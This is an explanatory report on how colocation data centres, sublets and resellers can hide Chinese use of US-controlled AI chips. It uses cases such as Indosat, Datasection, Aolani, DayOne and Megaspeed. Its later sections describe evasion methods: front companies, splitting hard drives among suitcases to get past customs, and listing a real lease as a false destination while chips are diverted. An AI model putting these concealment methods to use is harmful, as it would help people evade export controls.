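# How colocation data centres can hide Chinese use of AI chips behind international operators

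## What colocation is and what US chip controls restrict

Colocation data centres rent space, power, cooling and network connections to companies that install their own servers or their customers'. Banks, broadcasters and websites have rented space this way for decades. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the supply of the most powerful AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have continued to use such chips remotely in other countries, often in rented data-centre space. Four different companies can own the building, own the chips, run the cloud service and use it, so a Chinese user may not appear in the building operator's records.

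Colocation facilities make up more than 90 percent of the world's public data centres and hold roughly a fifth of global computing capacity, according to *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026). Their share of capacity is presumably lower because the largest technology companies build enormous campuses for their own use.

### Ways of renting a data centre

In retail colocation, a customer rents a cabinet (a locked rack about two metres tall) or a cage (a fenced-off area containing several cabinets). Dozens of tenants may share one room. Retail space suits small installations. A server with eight AI chips of the Nvidia H100 generation draws around ten kilowatts, and many older cabinets can power at most one such server.

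Large AI installations tend to go into wholesale colocation, where one tenant leases a whole hall or building, usually for years, and pays per megawatt of power reserved. The landlord runs the generators and cooling. In a powered shell, the landlord provides only the building, an electricity supply and a fibre-optic connection, and the tenant installs the cooling and power distribution.

Unlike a colocation tenant, a cloud customer rents the use of servers over a network and never enters the building. The two services are easy to confuse because a cloud company is often a colocation tenant itself, with its servers in another company's data centre.

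| Arrangement | Who owns the servers | Who holds the keys | Who administers the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail colocation | The tenant or its customer | The operator controls the building and the room; the tenant has access to its own cabinet or cage | The servers' owner, usually from a distance |
| Wholesale colocation | The tenant, or a company to which it sublets | The operator controls the building; the tenant often controls the door of its hall | The servers' owner, usually from a distance |
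| Powered shell | The tenant, or a company to which it sublets | The tenant, for nearly the whole building | The servers' owner; the tenant also runs the cooling and power equipment |
| Cloud service | The cloud company | The cloud company, or the operator whose space it rents | The cloud company runs the underlying machines; the customer controls what it has rented, from one program up to whole servers |

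Contracts vary, and the table shows only the usual pattern. The people who handle a server and the people who administer it can also be different. Many operators sell a service called "remote hands", in which their technicians swap a failed part or move a cable on the tenant's instructions. These technicians don't have the server's password, and the administrator who does may live on another continent.

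*Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations*, an advisory from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, makes a related distinction between operators that only host their tenants' AI servers and operators that sell the use of AI chips as a service. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that does most AI work.) One company can do both in the same building, so readers can infer little from the label "data centre company" about what a firm owns or whom it serves.

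### Operator, tenant, compute provider, end user

Almost every case involves the same four roles. The operator runs the building. The tenant signs the lease or hosting contract with the operator. The compute provider owns or leases AI servers and rents out access to them over a network. The end user runs its work on the chips.

In a hypothetical example, a different company fills each role. A Malaysian operator owns a building in Johor, at the southern tip of peninsular Malaysia, and leases a three-megawatt hall in it to a Singaporean tenant. The tenant owns no AI chips and sublets the hall to a Dutch compute provider, which installs 256 servers holding 2,048 H100 chips. The Dutch company then rents the whole cluster for a year to the end user, a Shenzhen robotics firm that trains vision models. The firm's engineers log in from Shenzhen every day and have never visited Johor.

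Such a chain can arise for ordinary commercial reasons. Data centre space is scarce. Shah and Feldman describe vacancies near zero for the third year in a row and tenants taking whatever they can get. A company that reserved a hall early can profit by subletting it, and a compute provider with servers on order may have no time to negotiate its own lease. Each company has a contract with the next one in the chain, and the operator's contract is with the Singaporean tenant. Chains can also be much shorter. A large cloud company may own the building and the servers and sell directly to the end user, filling every role except the end user's.

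### Which chips the United States controls

The US controls AI chip exports through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. BIS sorts controlled goods into numbered categories. Advanced AI chips fall under category 3A090, and the computers and circuit boards that contain them fall under category 4A090. Category 4A090 matters because most buyers order complete servers.

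The main yardstick is total processing performance (TPP). As Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, explain the calculation, it multiplies a chip's advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers in those operations. For the H100, working with 8-bit numbers:

TPP = 1,978.9 × 8 ≈ 15,831

Another measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. For the H100, that is 15,831 ÷ 814, or about 19.4.

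BIS set the current limits in October 2023. According to the law firm alert *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, a chip falls into the stricter part of the category, 3A090.a, if its TPP is 4,800 or more, or if its TPP is 1,600 or more and its performance density is 5.92 or more. The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 limit. BIS added the density test to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips into the equivalent of a restricted one. A hypothetical chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7, so it falls under 3A090.a. If its area were 800 square millimetres, its density would be 2.5 and it would fall outside 3A090.a. A less strict part of the category, 3A090.b, covers weaker products such as Nvidia's L40.

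Chip makers designed products to stay below these limits. According to Patel and colleagues, these companies had lawfully shipped over a million accelerators made specifically for China by January 2025, including the Nvidia H20.

The US may license sales to China of some chips above the limits. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for some applications, and BIS's *News and Updates* page gives the Nvidia H200 and the AMD MI325X as examples. The text in the Federal Register caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume sent to US customers, and it requires the recipient to carry out know-your-customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips.

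### Movements, owners and listed companies

The EAR still apply to a chip after it leaves the United States. BIS's *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the regulations, covers all US-origin items "wherever located" and certain foreign-made goods that derive from US technology. The foreign-made category matters here because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips. Whether the sale of a covered item needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use.

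Three kinds of transaction can trigger a licence requirement. An export is a shipment out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. If the Dutch company in the example imports its servers from California into Singapore and later sends them to Johor in Malaysia, the first shipment is an export and the second is a reexport. If the servers only pass through Singapore, BIS treats the journey as an export to Malaysia. If the company then sells the servers to another tenant in the same hall, the sale is an in-country transfer, even though the servers have not moved.

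US chip controls use lists of countries to set restrictions by destination. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that China includes Hong Kong for this purpose. The chip rules name Macau separately and treat it the same way.

A Chinese company cannot escape the licence requirement by buying through a subsidiary abroad. Since November 17, 2023, BIS has required a licence for advanced chips that go to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company operates. This requirement was partly moved into a broader rule in January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule. After the Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule, some exporters doubted that the requirement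 still applied. BIS confirmed that it did in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

The Entity List names organisations whose activities BIS considers contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a licence to send them controlled goods, and BIS generally presumes it will refuse one. Until September 2025, the restrictions applied only to the listed companies themselves, so an unlisted subsidiary could keep buying. BIS then extended them to any company at least half owned by listed firms, but BIS (2025) suspended the extension for one year from November 10, 2025, unless the agency prolonged the suspension.

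### Why logging in was not an export

All of these rules concern where the hardware goes, who receives it and who owns it. The robotics firm in Shenzhen sends data and programs to Johor and gets back a trained model, but it receives no hardware.

According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this position in 2014. On BIS's reading, the provider was selling a service and the chips had not passed to anyone, although one could argue that renting a whole cluster to a new customer changes the chips' "end user", which is what defines an in-country transfer.

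From late 2023, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a US licence to buy even one H100, but it usually needed no licence to rent a thousand of them from a nearby firm.

Even before the rules changed, Greenberg Traurig warned that selling GPU services to a Chinese military end user might violate the controls. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026, now requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that give Chinese-headquartered companies a significant volume of computing power remotely. It also makes assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments that Morrison Foerster calls contestable, so the lawfulness of past renting may not be entirely settled.

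### Renting, concealment and smuggling

Lawful remote renting, concealment of a user or owner, and physical smuggling differ legally and in the traces they leave, but public discussion often treats them as the same thing.

In lawful remote renting, a compute provider that obtained its chips properly rents them to a Chinese customer and does not hide this from anyone entitled to know. The chips stay where they are, and their ownership does not change. Patel and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had "unfettered access to GPUs outside their borders" through various cloud companies. They were criticising the rules, which did not forbid this. Such renting may now require a licence if the volume is large enough.

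Concealment means keeping the Chinese user or owner out of the records that the operator, the supplier or a regulator sees. It does not require moving the chips. How serious it is depends on what is hidden. A Chinese company that buys H100s through a front company in Singapore evades the 2023 licence requirement. A Chinese company that rented under another firm's name before November 2026 may have broken a contract without breaking export law, because the renting itself usually needed no licence. Many companies also hold assets through subsidiaries or keep their customer lists confidential for reasons unrelated to chips. "Masking" covers all such arrangements, lawful or not, so the term does not imply wrongdoing.

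Physical smuggling means moving chips to a place where the law forbids them. Patel and colleagues describe traders who reexported restricted Nvidia chips to China from unrestricted countries, and report "a meaningful number" of H100s on offer from clouds and marketplaces inside China. Lawyers use the somewhat broader term "diversion" for any movement of chips to a place or an owner outside the terms of the export authorisation.

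A single scheme can combine concealment with smuggling, as when a front company buys servers for a data centre in Malaysia and then ships them to China. But evidence of one is weak evidence of the other. A Chinese company's large cloud bill in Johor, for example, suggests if anything that the chips are still in the data centre and being used.

*Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China's AI chip access*, a 2025 Reuters story published by DealStreetAsia, refers to US pressure on Malaysia not to let Chinese firms use the region as a "backdoor" to US-made chips. "Backdoor" here means access through a third country, chiefly through renting, rather than the computer security sense of a hidden way to enter or control a device.

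### Why Johor

Much of this activity is in Southeast Asia, especially in Johor. The state's first advantage is its location, just across a narrow strait from Singapore. Singapore has long been the region's main data centre hub, but its government halted new construction for three years, until January 2022, because of power and water shortages. It later promised only 300 megawatts of additional capacity in the near term. Companies that wanted to be close to Singapore's networks could build in Johor instead, where land and electricity are cheap and signals reach Singapore's data centres with little delay.

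Chinese companies added to the demand for data centres in Malaysia. In 2021 the Chinese government issued a three-year plan that urged the country's data centre operators to expand abroad, especially in countries in its Belt and Road investment programme, such as Malaysia. GDS Holdings, one of the largest Chinese operators, opened a very large campus in Johor about two years later. It then reduced its stake in the Singapore-based subsidiary that ran its foreign sites, which became a separate company called DayOne in January 2025. Its chief executive said the split had always been planned because the two businesses work under different regulatory regimes. Lee Ting Han, a Johor official responsible for data centres, thought Chinese firms were rebranding to widen their client base at a time of trade tension. Neither explanation implies anything improper. An analyst at the consultancy DC Byte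 named Malaysia's closeness to China and relatively low political friction as further attractions. DealStreetAsia lists Tencent, Huawei and Alibaba among the investors in Malaysia, along with Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

Estimates of the building boom vary with what the estimator counts. Patel and colleagues, who track individual sites, found about 3 gigawatts of capacity under construction or planned over a few years in Malaysia alone, as much as Meta used worldwide to serve all its traffic at the start of 2024. The property consultancy Knight Frank counted far less capacity in operation. In December 2024, it found 12 data centres running in Johor with a total of about 370 megawatts, and 28 more planned with about 900 megawatts. None of these figures shows who logs in to the data centres, so they don't measure Chinese use.

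The data centre industry has kept growing. Stan (2026), in *Southeast Asia data centre investment to hit $35bn by 2031*, reports an estimate by the research firm Arizton that Malaysia leads a regional pipeline of 6 gigawatts. Opposition has grown too. By late 2024, a committee set up by the state of Johor had rejected about 30 percent of data centre applications over water and energy use, and AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) describes the country's first protests against a data centre, at a complex in Johor. In July 2025 the Malaysian government began to require permits for the export, trans-shipment and transit of high-performance US chips. The rule was aimed at chips leaving the country, so Chinese data centres still had some room to import chips for use in Malaysia.

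That room has since shrunk. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). The US restrictions of November have put at risk the projects that depended on Chinese AI companies as customers.

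## How chains of owners, landlords and resellers separate a Chinese user from the chips

A company that handles an AI server normally has contracts only with its own supplier and customer. One company in a chain can therefore know the Chinese user well while another, two contracts away, has never heard of it.

In the hypothetical Johor cluster, suppose the Shenzhen robotics firm now rents through a reseller in Tokyo instead of directly from the Dutch compute provider. Six transactions then connect Nvidia to the firm. The table lists these transactions for one of the cluster's 256 servers.

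| Transaction | Main documents | Names on them | What stays off the papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sells eight H100 chips to a server builder | Purchase order, invoice, export classification | Nvidia and the builder | The server's buyer, location and user, unless Nvidia asks |
| The builder sells the finished server to the Dutch company | Invoice, packing list with serial number, air waybill, customs declarations, often a statement of end use | The builder, the Dutch company and the delivery address | The customers to whom the Dutch company will rent the server |
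| The Malaysian operator leases the hall to the Singaporean tenant | Lease, reservation of power | The operator and the tenant | The Dutch company, unless the lease obliges the tenant to disclose a sublease |
| The Singaporean tenant sublets the hall to the Dutch company | Sublease, list of people with access | The tenant and the Dutch company | The server's invoice and the Dutch company's customers |
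| The Dutch company rents the cluster to the reseller | Service contract, monthly bills | The Dutch company and the reseller | The Shenzhen firm |
| The reseller rents the cluster to the Shenzhen firm | Service contract, user accounts | The reseller and the Shenzhen firm | The building's owner and the history of the server's purchase |

No name appears in both the operator's lease and the reseller's contract, so an inspector with only the operator's files could not identify the Shenzhen firm. The Shenzhen firm has no invoice or customs form to show whether the server reached Johor lawfully.

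Companies can know more than their paperwork suggests. Nvidia's field operations, finance and compliance teams clear every cloud partner before it can receive products, even through a server builder, according to a spokesperson quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. But Nvidia depends partly on the partner's answers, which can go out of date. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, describes a Beijing technology firm that took over a lease for 200 AI servers in Malaysia, which the data centre had originally set aside for an American cloud company. If the supplier's paperwork listed the American company as the user, it became wrong even though the servers had not moved.

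Some companies buy servers only as an investment. In January 2025 Adam Ooi, a director at a Malaysian family office, put $5 million into a fund that buys AI servers and leases them out. According to Huang and Lin, the fund's manager secured customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia and then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a data centre in Malaysia. Ooi recalled the sales pitch as "we should move fast before the rules tighten up". Investors in such a fund may never deal with the servers' users.

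The operator's role can also be split. The w.media article *MRCB enters data center market with 65 MW project in Bukit Jalil* describes a 65-megawatt project in Bukit Jalil, a district of Kuala Lumpur, on land owned by a subsidiary of the Malaysian property group MRCB. A company called PASB will be both tenant and operator under a ten-year lease, and will build, maintain and run the site with the local unit of Inspur, a Chinese server group. TechNode Global reports a looser plan, so far only a memorandum of understanding, in which the Malaysian group DPS would keep the land and infrastructure while Xinfengwei, an international technology partner, would bring in customers and manage daily business. Both projects name these partners openly, but someone who knew only the landlord's name would miss them.

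Resellers can leave even less of a record of the user. Quartz's *Nvidia chips are banned in China* cites a Wall Street Journal finding that Chinese engineers were using Nvidia servers abroad through brokers, and that some stayed anonymous by using cryptocurrency. The company that owns the servers may then know the user only as a paying account.

### INF Tech and Indosat

In mid-2024 the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison paid about $100 million for 32 GB200 racks from Aivres, a Silicon Valley server builder that buys its chips from Nvidia. The intended user was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care. Each rack holds 72 chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the successor to the H100's, so the order came to 2,304 chips at roughly $43,000 each, including the rest of the rack.

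The Wall Street Journal traced this chain in a report on November 12, 2025. It quoted Thea Kendler, a Mayer Brown partner who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Biden, according to the firm's *How a Chinese AI Company Worked Around U.S. Rules* (2025). The report's summary line, reproduced in The Wire China's *The Daily Roundup* (2025), described the chips in Indonesia as "ready to help" INF Tech, the Shanghai company, which may have barely started using them by then.

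Indosat bought the racks only after Aivres had lined up INF Tech as the customer, according to Fudzilla's *China taps Nvidia kit through a maze of middlemen*. Representatives of Fudan University, where INF Tech's founder Qi Yuan is a professor, were around during the negotiations. Aivres, which sold the chips, and Indosat, which owned them, therefore both knew at the time of the sale that INF Tech would use them. Neither could claim otherwise, as a telecoms company could if it bought servers first and found a Chinese customer later. It is unclear whether Nvidia knew that INF Tech was the customer when it supplied Aivres.

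The deal was nevertheless legal, according to lawyers cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. The buyer, Indosat, is Indonesian and kept the racks, and it needed no US licence to rent out their use. Critics worried more that a blacklisted Chinese company could copy the arrangement.

Inspur owns a third of Aivres's parent company, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*. The US blacklisted Inspur in 2023 over claims that it had worked on supercomputers for the Chinese military. BIS's suspended ownership rule would extend the restrictions to subsidiaries at least 50 percent owned by one or more listed companies, so Inspur's stake alone would not be enough. Aivres can therefore buy from Nvidia like any other American server builder.

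The racks went to Jakarta, and INF Tech obtained use of them, so PC Gamer's statement that the chips "made their way to China" is misleading. Indosat operates the machines, but it is unclear who owns the building.

### Tencent and Datasection

Datasection, a Tokyo-listed company, was known mainly for data analytics and marketing services before it turned to AI infrastructure. In July 2025 it agreed to pay $272 million for 5,000 Blackwell B200 chips for a site in Osaka, according to an article on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. A three-year customer contract worth $406 million supported the purchase. Datasection would describe the customer only as one of the world's largest cloud service providers.

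If the contract covers all 5,000 chips around the clock, the customer pays about $3.10 per chip per hour:

$406 million ÷ (5,000 chips × 26,280 hours) ≈ $3.09

Datasection would take in about one and a half times the price of the chips before paying for space, power and staff. This helps to explain how a marketing company could enter the business. It could show lenders and suppliers that a customer had committed to pay more than the hardware cost.

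By December 2025 the contracts had passed $1.2 billion and covered a large part of about 15,000 Blackwell chips. The Financial Times named the customer as Tencent, citing people familiar with the matter. It wrote that Tencent's relationship with Datasection ran "via a third party", as quoted in Wccftech's *China Tencent gains access to Nvidia Blackwell AI chips*. Barron's also named Tencent, citing a source who had learned of the connection through business dealings in Japan, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, neither confirmed nor denied this, saying "I don't say yes; I don't say no," according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Blackwell chips reach China's Tencent via Japanese cloud service*.

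Datasection identifies an intermediary in its accounts: NauNau Japan, a Tokyo company it calls a business alliance partner. NauNau accounted for ¥30.5 billion of Datasection's ¥33.6 billion in revenue in the year to March 2026, and almost all of its income from AI infrastructure, according to w.media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026). Datasection did not name the customer behind NauNau, citing confidentiality obligations.

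The company's Sydney project involves the fullest set of intermediaries. Lee and Chen report in *Inventec wins Datasection server deal to supply first B300 AI supercluster* that Datasection agreed to buy 1,250 servers with 10,000 B300 chips, a later Blackwell model, from the Taiwanese manufacturer Inventec. It planned to install them from July 2026 in SYD1, a building on the edge of Sydney's central business district. SYD1 belongs to DigiCo Infrastructure REIT, a property trust. Datasection runs its clusters on cloud software called TAIZA, which it operates with CUDO Ventures of London. If the Sydney revenue also passes through NauNau, DigiCo's contract with Datasection is two contracts away from the end user. Benzinga (2025) says Datasection operates the Osaka data centre, which leaves open who owns the building.

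Datasection owned the chips that Tencent rented, and it kept Tencent's name from the public and from its own shareholders. It did tell shareholders that one customer behind one intermediary brought in nearly all of its AI revenue, which is arguably more important to an investor than the name. Companies often agree to keep a large customer's name confidential, and such an agreement doesn't prevent them from giving the name to a supplier or regulator who asks. The OECD's *Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips* (2025) finds no violation of the rules in force at the time, despite the word "circumvents" in its title.

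### ByteDance and Aolani

The largest documented deal involves Aolani, a cloud company founded in Singapore in late 2023 with a holding company in the Cayman Islands. Aolani began renting H100 servers in Malaysia to ByteDance in February 2025. On March 12, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that the two companies were working to deploy about 500 Blackwell racks in Malaysia. At 72 chips a rack, that is about 36,000 chips.

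The hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion, or around $5 million a rack. Indosat had paid about $3.1 million a rack, though the Aolani estimate may include networking and other equipment. Aivres was again the supplier, according to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips*. ByteDance planned to use the chips for research and development outside China and to meet demand from customers worldwide. It was also considering a cluster of more than 7,000 B200 chips in Indonesia.

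Nvidia knew about all of this and raised no objection. It said, as it had when the press asked about Datasection, that the export rules "by design" allow clouds outside the controlled countries. Aolani told Reuters that it fully complies with the rules. Tom's Hardware reports that BIS was "on board", but cites no statement from the agency. ByteDance was not on the Entity List. The public learned of the plan from unnamed people familiar with it, so ByteDance and Aolani evidently had not meant to announce it, but companies seldom announce their cloud contracts.

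The financing is harder to judge. Aolani had about $100 million of hardware when it took on an expansion 25 times that size. Somebody had reportedly made the first payments, but Tom's Hardware found it unclear who was funding the project. If Aolani borrowed the money, bought the racks at its own risk and rented them out, ByteDance was a cloud customer. If ByteDance paid for the racks and controlled them, US officials could argue that Aolani had bought them on its behalf, which would have required a licence. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* makes the same distinction in its report on Megaspeed, another Singapore company with data-centre customers in China. The reporting on Aolani does not establish that it bought the racks on ByteDance's behalf.

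At least some of Aolani's GB200 racks were in place by July 2026, when the software company Rafay (2026) announced that it was helping to run Nvidia's system software on them. In September, Aolani (2026) announced an agreement with Nvidia that includes revenue sharing and credit support. The agreement would add 22,000 chips in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, bringing Aolani's total to more than 48,000. That leaves about 26,000 chips already deployed or committed, 10,000 fewer than the Journal's figure for ByteDance alone. The plan may have shrunk or slipped, or Aolani may count differently. Its announcement lists customers only by type, such as start-ups and institutions in Southeast Asia, and does not mention ByteDance.

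Tom's Hardware does not name the owner of the building that was to hold ByteDance's racks. Aolani's later plans suggest it generally rents space. In October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026), it signed letters of intent for up to 500 megawatts at several Malaysian sites, where it would supply the AI equipment itself. It had committed to about 80 megawatts in 2026. A letter of intent is weaker than a lease, and Xinhua does not name the landlords.

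Nvidia has since begun requiring its cloud partners to do at least 51 percent of their business with non-Chinese customers, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). Nvidia can enforce this quota only if the partners tell it which customers are Chinese, so it presumably expects them to. Deals of this kind may also need a US licence under the new remote-access rule described in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

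### The engineers with the hard drives

A smaller case involved deliberate disguise. In early March 2025, four engineers from a Chinese AI developer flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. According to Huang and Lin, the drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. The developer, which the article does not name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre and wanted to train a model there.

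Flying the data was faster, because 80 terabytes would take about 74 days to arrive over a steady connection of 100 megabits per second. The engineers had spent more than eight weeks in China preparing the data and adjusting the training program, because they expected large changes to be difficult once the data was abroad. They later flew home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves), while the servers stayed in Malaysia.

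The developer had used the same data centre in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. Nvidia and its vendors then began auditing the end users of AI chips more strictly. Late in 2024 the data centre asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company instead, which both thought might attract less scrutiny. The developer registered a company in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. For the trip in March, the engineers divided the drives among four suitcases to avoid raising suspicion at Malaysian customs, whereas the year before they had carried them in one piece of luggage.

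The data centre therefore knew who its customer was and suggested the new name itself. The deception was aimed at the auditors, who were meant to see a Malaysian company, and at customs officers, who were meant to see four ordinary travellers. The usual worry about colocation is nearly the opposite, that a tenant will deceive its landlord. A check that relied on the data centre to report its Chinese customers would have failed here.

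Hiding the user did not make the renting illegal. Huang and Lin wrote that the layers of intermediaries made it "opaque" whether anyone was violating US rules or guidance. In May 2025, after the trip, the Commerce Department warned American companies to take steps to prevent customers from using US chips to train Chinese AI models. A week after the article appeared, Malaysia's government was looking into the reports of Chinese use, according to Fortune (2025).

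The evidence for this case comes from people involved in the planning and one corporate registry document. It concerns a single company, and how many others have done the same is unknown.

### GDS and DayOne

Chinese-founded data centre operators have also somewhat distanced their foreign businesses from their Chinese origins. The leading example is DayOne, the former foreign arm of GDS, which GDS founded in 2022 as GDS International, according to Data Center Dynamics' *GDS rebrands international unit as DayOne*.

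The January 2025 name change followed a change in ownership. On December 31, 2024, investment from new shareholders reduced GDS's stake from 52.7 percent to 35.6 percent, and GDS stopped treating the company as a subsidiary in its accounts, according to its annual results, *2024年第四季度及全年業績公告* (2025). By November 2026, GDS's stake had fallen to 19.4 percent. The investment firms Coatue and Hillhouse each held slightly more, about 19.5 percent, according to 杨 (2026) in *数据中心建造商 DayOne 冲刺纳斯达克*, on the Chinese news site DoNews.

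GDS and DayOne kept some ties. William Huang, the chairman and chief executive of GDS, also chaired DayOne as of January 2026, according to Mingtiandi, an Asian property news site. DayOne says its governance, operations, finance and technology are separate from those of GDS. Asia Tech Review's *DayOne* describes the method as simple enough for others to copy: a Chinese company moves its foreign assets into a new firm, reduces its own stake, brings in well-known investors and perhaps chooses a better name.

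The dilution may matter legally, because the 2023 licence requirement depends on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters. DayOne plainly had a Chinese parent when GDS owned 52.7 percent of it. That is much harder to argue now that GDS owns 19.4 percent and two other shareholders each own more, though sceptics can cite the chairman that GDS and DayOne share. The question hardly arises for most of DayOne's business, because DayOne is a wholesale landlord, usually on contracts of 10 to 15 years, and its customers install their own servers.

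DayOne was fairly open about its dependence on one of those customers in the prospectus it publicly filed in October 2026 for a share listing in New York. *字节撑起近七成生意，数据中心DayOne 赴美上市遇冷？* (郑, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that the largest customer provided 69.4 percent of revenue in 2025 and 69.2 percent in the first half of 2026. The prospectus described this customer as a technology company with a leading short-video platform, and The Information, a technology news outlet, identified it as ByteDance. By September 2026 ByteDance had reserved 838 megawatts in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland for its video and e-commerce businesses, according to 杨. The second-largest customer, the American company Oracle, provided about 15 percent of revenue in the first half of the year.

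DayOne's origins and shareholders are on the public record. The new name may make a Western client less likely to think of GDS, but anyone who checks the ownership will find the connection in minutes.

Public records show much less about the chips inside. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) that DayOne's main campus in Johor supplies 473 megawatts to computing equipment and holds AI chips equivalent to about 584,000 H100s. It bases this on satellite and drone images, cooling equipment and company disclosures. It believes the chips are Nvidia H100s and B300s, but lists their owner as unknown.

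ByteDance would have needed a US licence to buy such chips for Johor. It could instead have leased halls there and rented the chips in them from a compute provider such as Aolani. The operator's main tenant and the owner of the servers would then be different companies. Oracle, by contrast, could own chips on the campus outright.

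## How a hosting site can cover the removal of chips

In the deals described so far, the chips apparently stayed where their owners had installed them, and the Chinese users accessed them remotely. A rented hall can also help hide chips that leave the building or never reach it.

### A real lease as a false destination

A buyer of AI servers often has to tell the seller where the servers will go. The address of a working data centre is a convincing answer, especially if the buyer really rents space there. The seller can look up the building and ask the operator whether the buyer is a tenant. These checks can confirm that the buyer has somewhere to put the servers, but not that the servers will be there in a month.

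Suppose the Dutch company in the Johor example orders 512 servers instead of 256 and lists the same three-megawatt hall as their destination. Half arrive and run normally, while the rest go from the port to a warehouse and then to China. The lease is genuine, and a visitor to the hall would find a busy cluster. The hall couldn't power all 512 servers, which would need about 5.1 megawatts at ten kilowatts each, but the seller would notice only if it knew the hall's power capacity.

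Chips can also be removed after delivery. Tom's Hardware describes US cases in which companies misdeclared shipments, bought through shell companies, or took the accelerators out of servers after an inspection. An emptied server can stay in its rack with its serial number in place, so a later count of servers might not reveal that the chips are gone.

The operator may not notice that chips have been removed. Without the servers' invoices, it has no list to check against the contents of the hall. Many wholesale tenants also pay for their reserved power whether they use it or not. Crates leaving through the loading bay could hold faulty machines being returned to the manufacturer. Even a half-empty hall is unremarkable, because tenants often reserve space long before their equipment arrives.

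Government inspectors have a similar problem. According to Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, BIS can consult licence applications and export filings, but these record past shipments and don't show which chips are on a site today. Ordinary record-keeping rules don't require companies to keep inventory logs. BIS does require inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from data centres in its Validated End User programme, which gives approved sites easier access to chips.

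The buyer's address is even less informative. Nvidia billed more than a fifth of its sales to buyers in Singapore, but a senior Singaporean official said in early 2025 that chips physically shipped there made up less than 1 percent of the company's revenue (Fortune, 2025). Most of that gap may be legitimate, since a company headquartered in Singapore can pay for servers in Johor or Texas.

### Megaspeed's origin and owners

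Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company with subsidiaries in Malaysia and elsewhere, is the company most widely suspected of using a data-centre business to hide the diversion of chips. US and Singaporean authorities are investigating it. No charges against it were public by December 1, 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

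Megaspeed grew out of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company that set up an offshore business in Singapore with money from the Chinese government, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. In November 2023, Huang Le Ltd. sold Megaspeed to a shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean who later ran Megaspeed. Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner four days after the sale, Thairath Online reports. In a letter his office published in 2025, Republican senator Tom Cotton named the chief executive as James Tan, a Singaporean living in Shanghai, who is presumably Tan Yong Pong.

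Megaspeed's ownership matters because, under the 2023 headquarters rule, it needed a US licence for its chips if its ultimate parent was Chinese. The sale to Tan took place in the month the rule came into force. The timing does not prove the sale was a sham, and a genuine sale to a Singaporean could legitimately have taken Megaspeed outside the rule, but critics doubt that it was genuine. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, concluded in *Covert Compute* that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China, a much weaker claim than that a Chinese company controls it.

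Megaspeed had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, according to Thairath Online, and did not explain how it paid for its chips. C4ADS puts its imports of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025 at $4.6 billion, about 800 times as much. A large customer's contract could explain where the money came from, as it did for Datasection, but Megaspeed has published nothing comparable.

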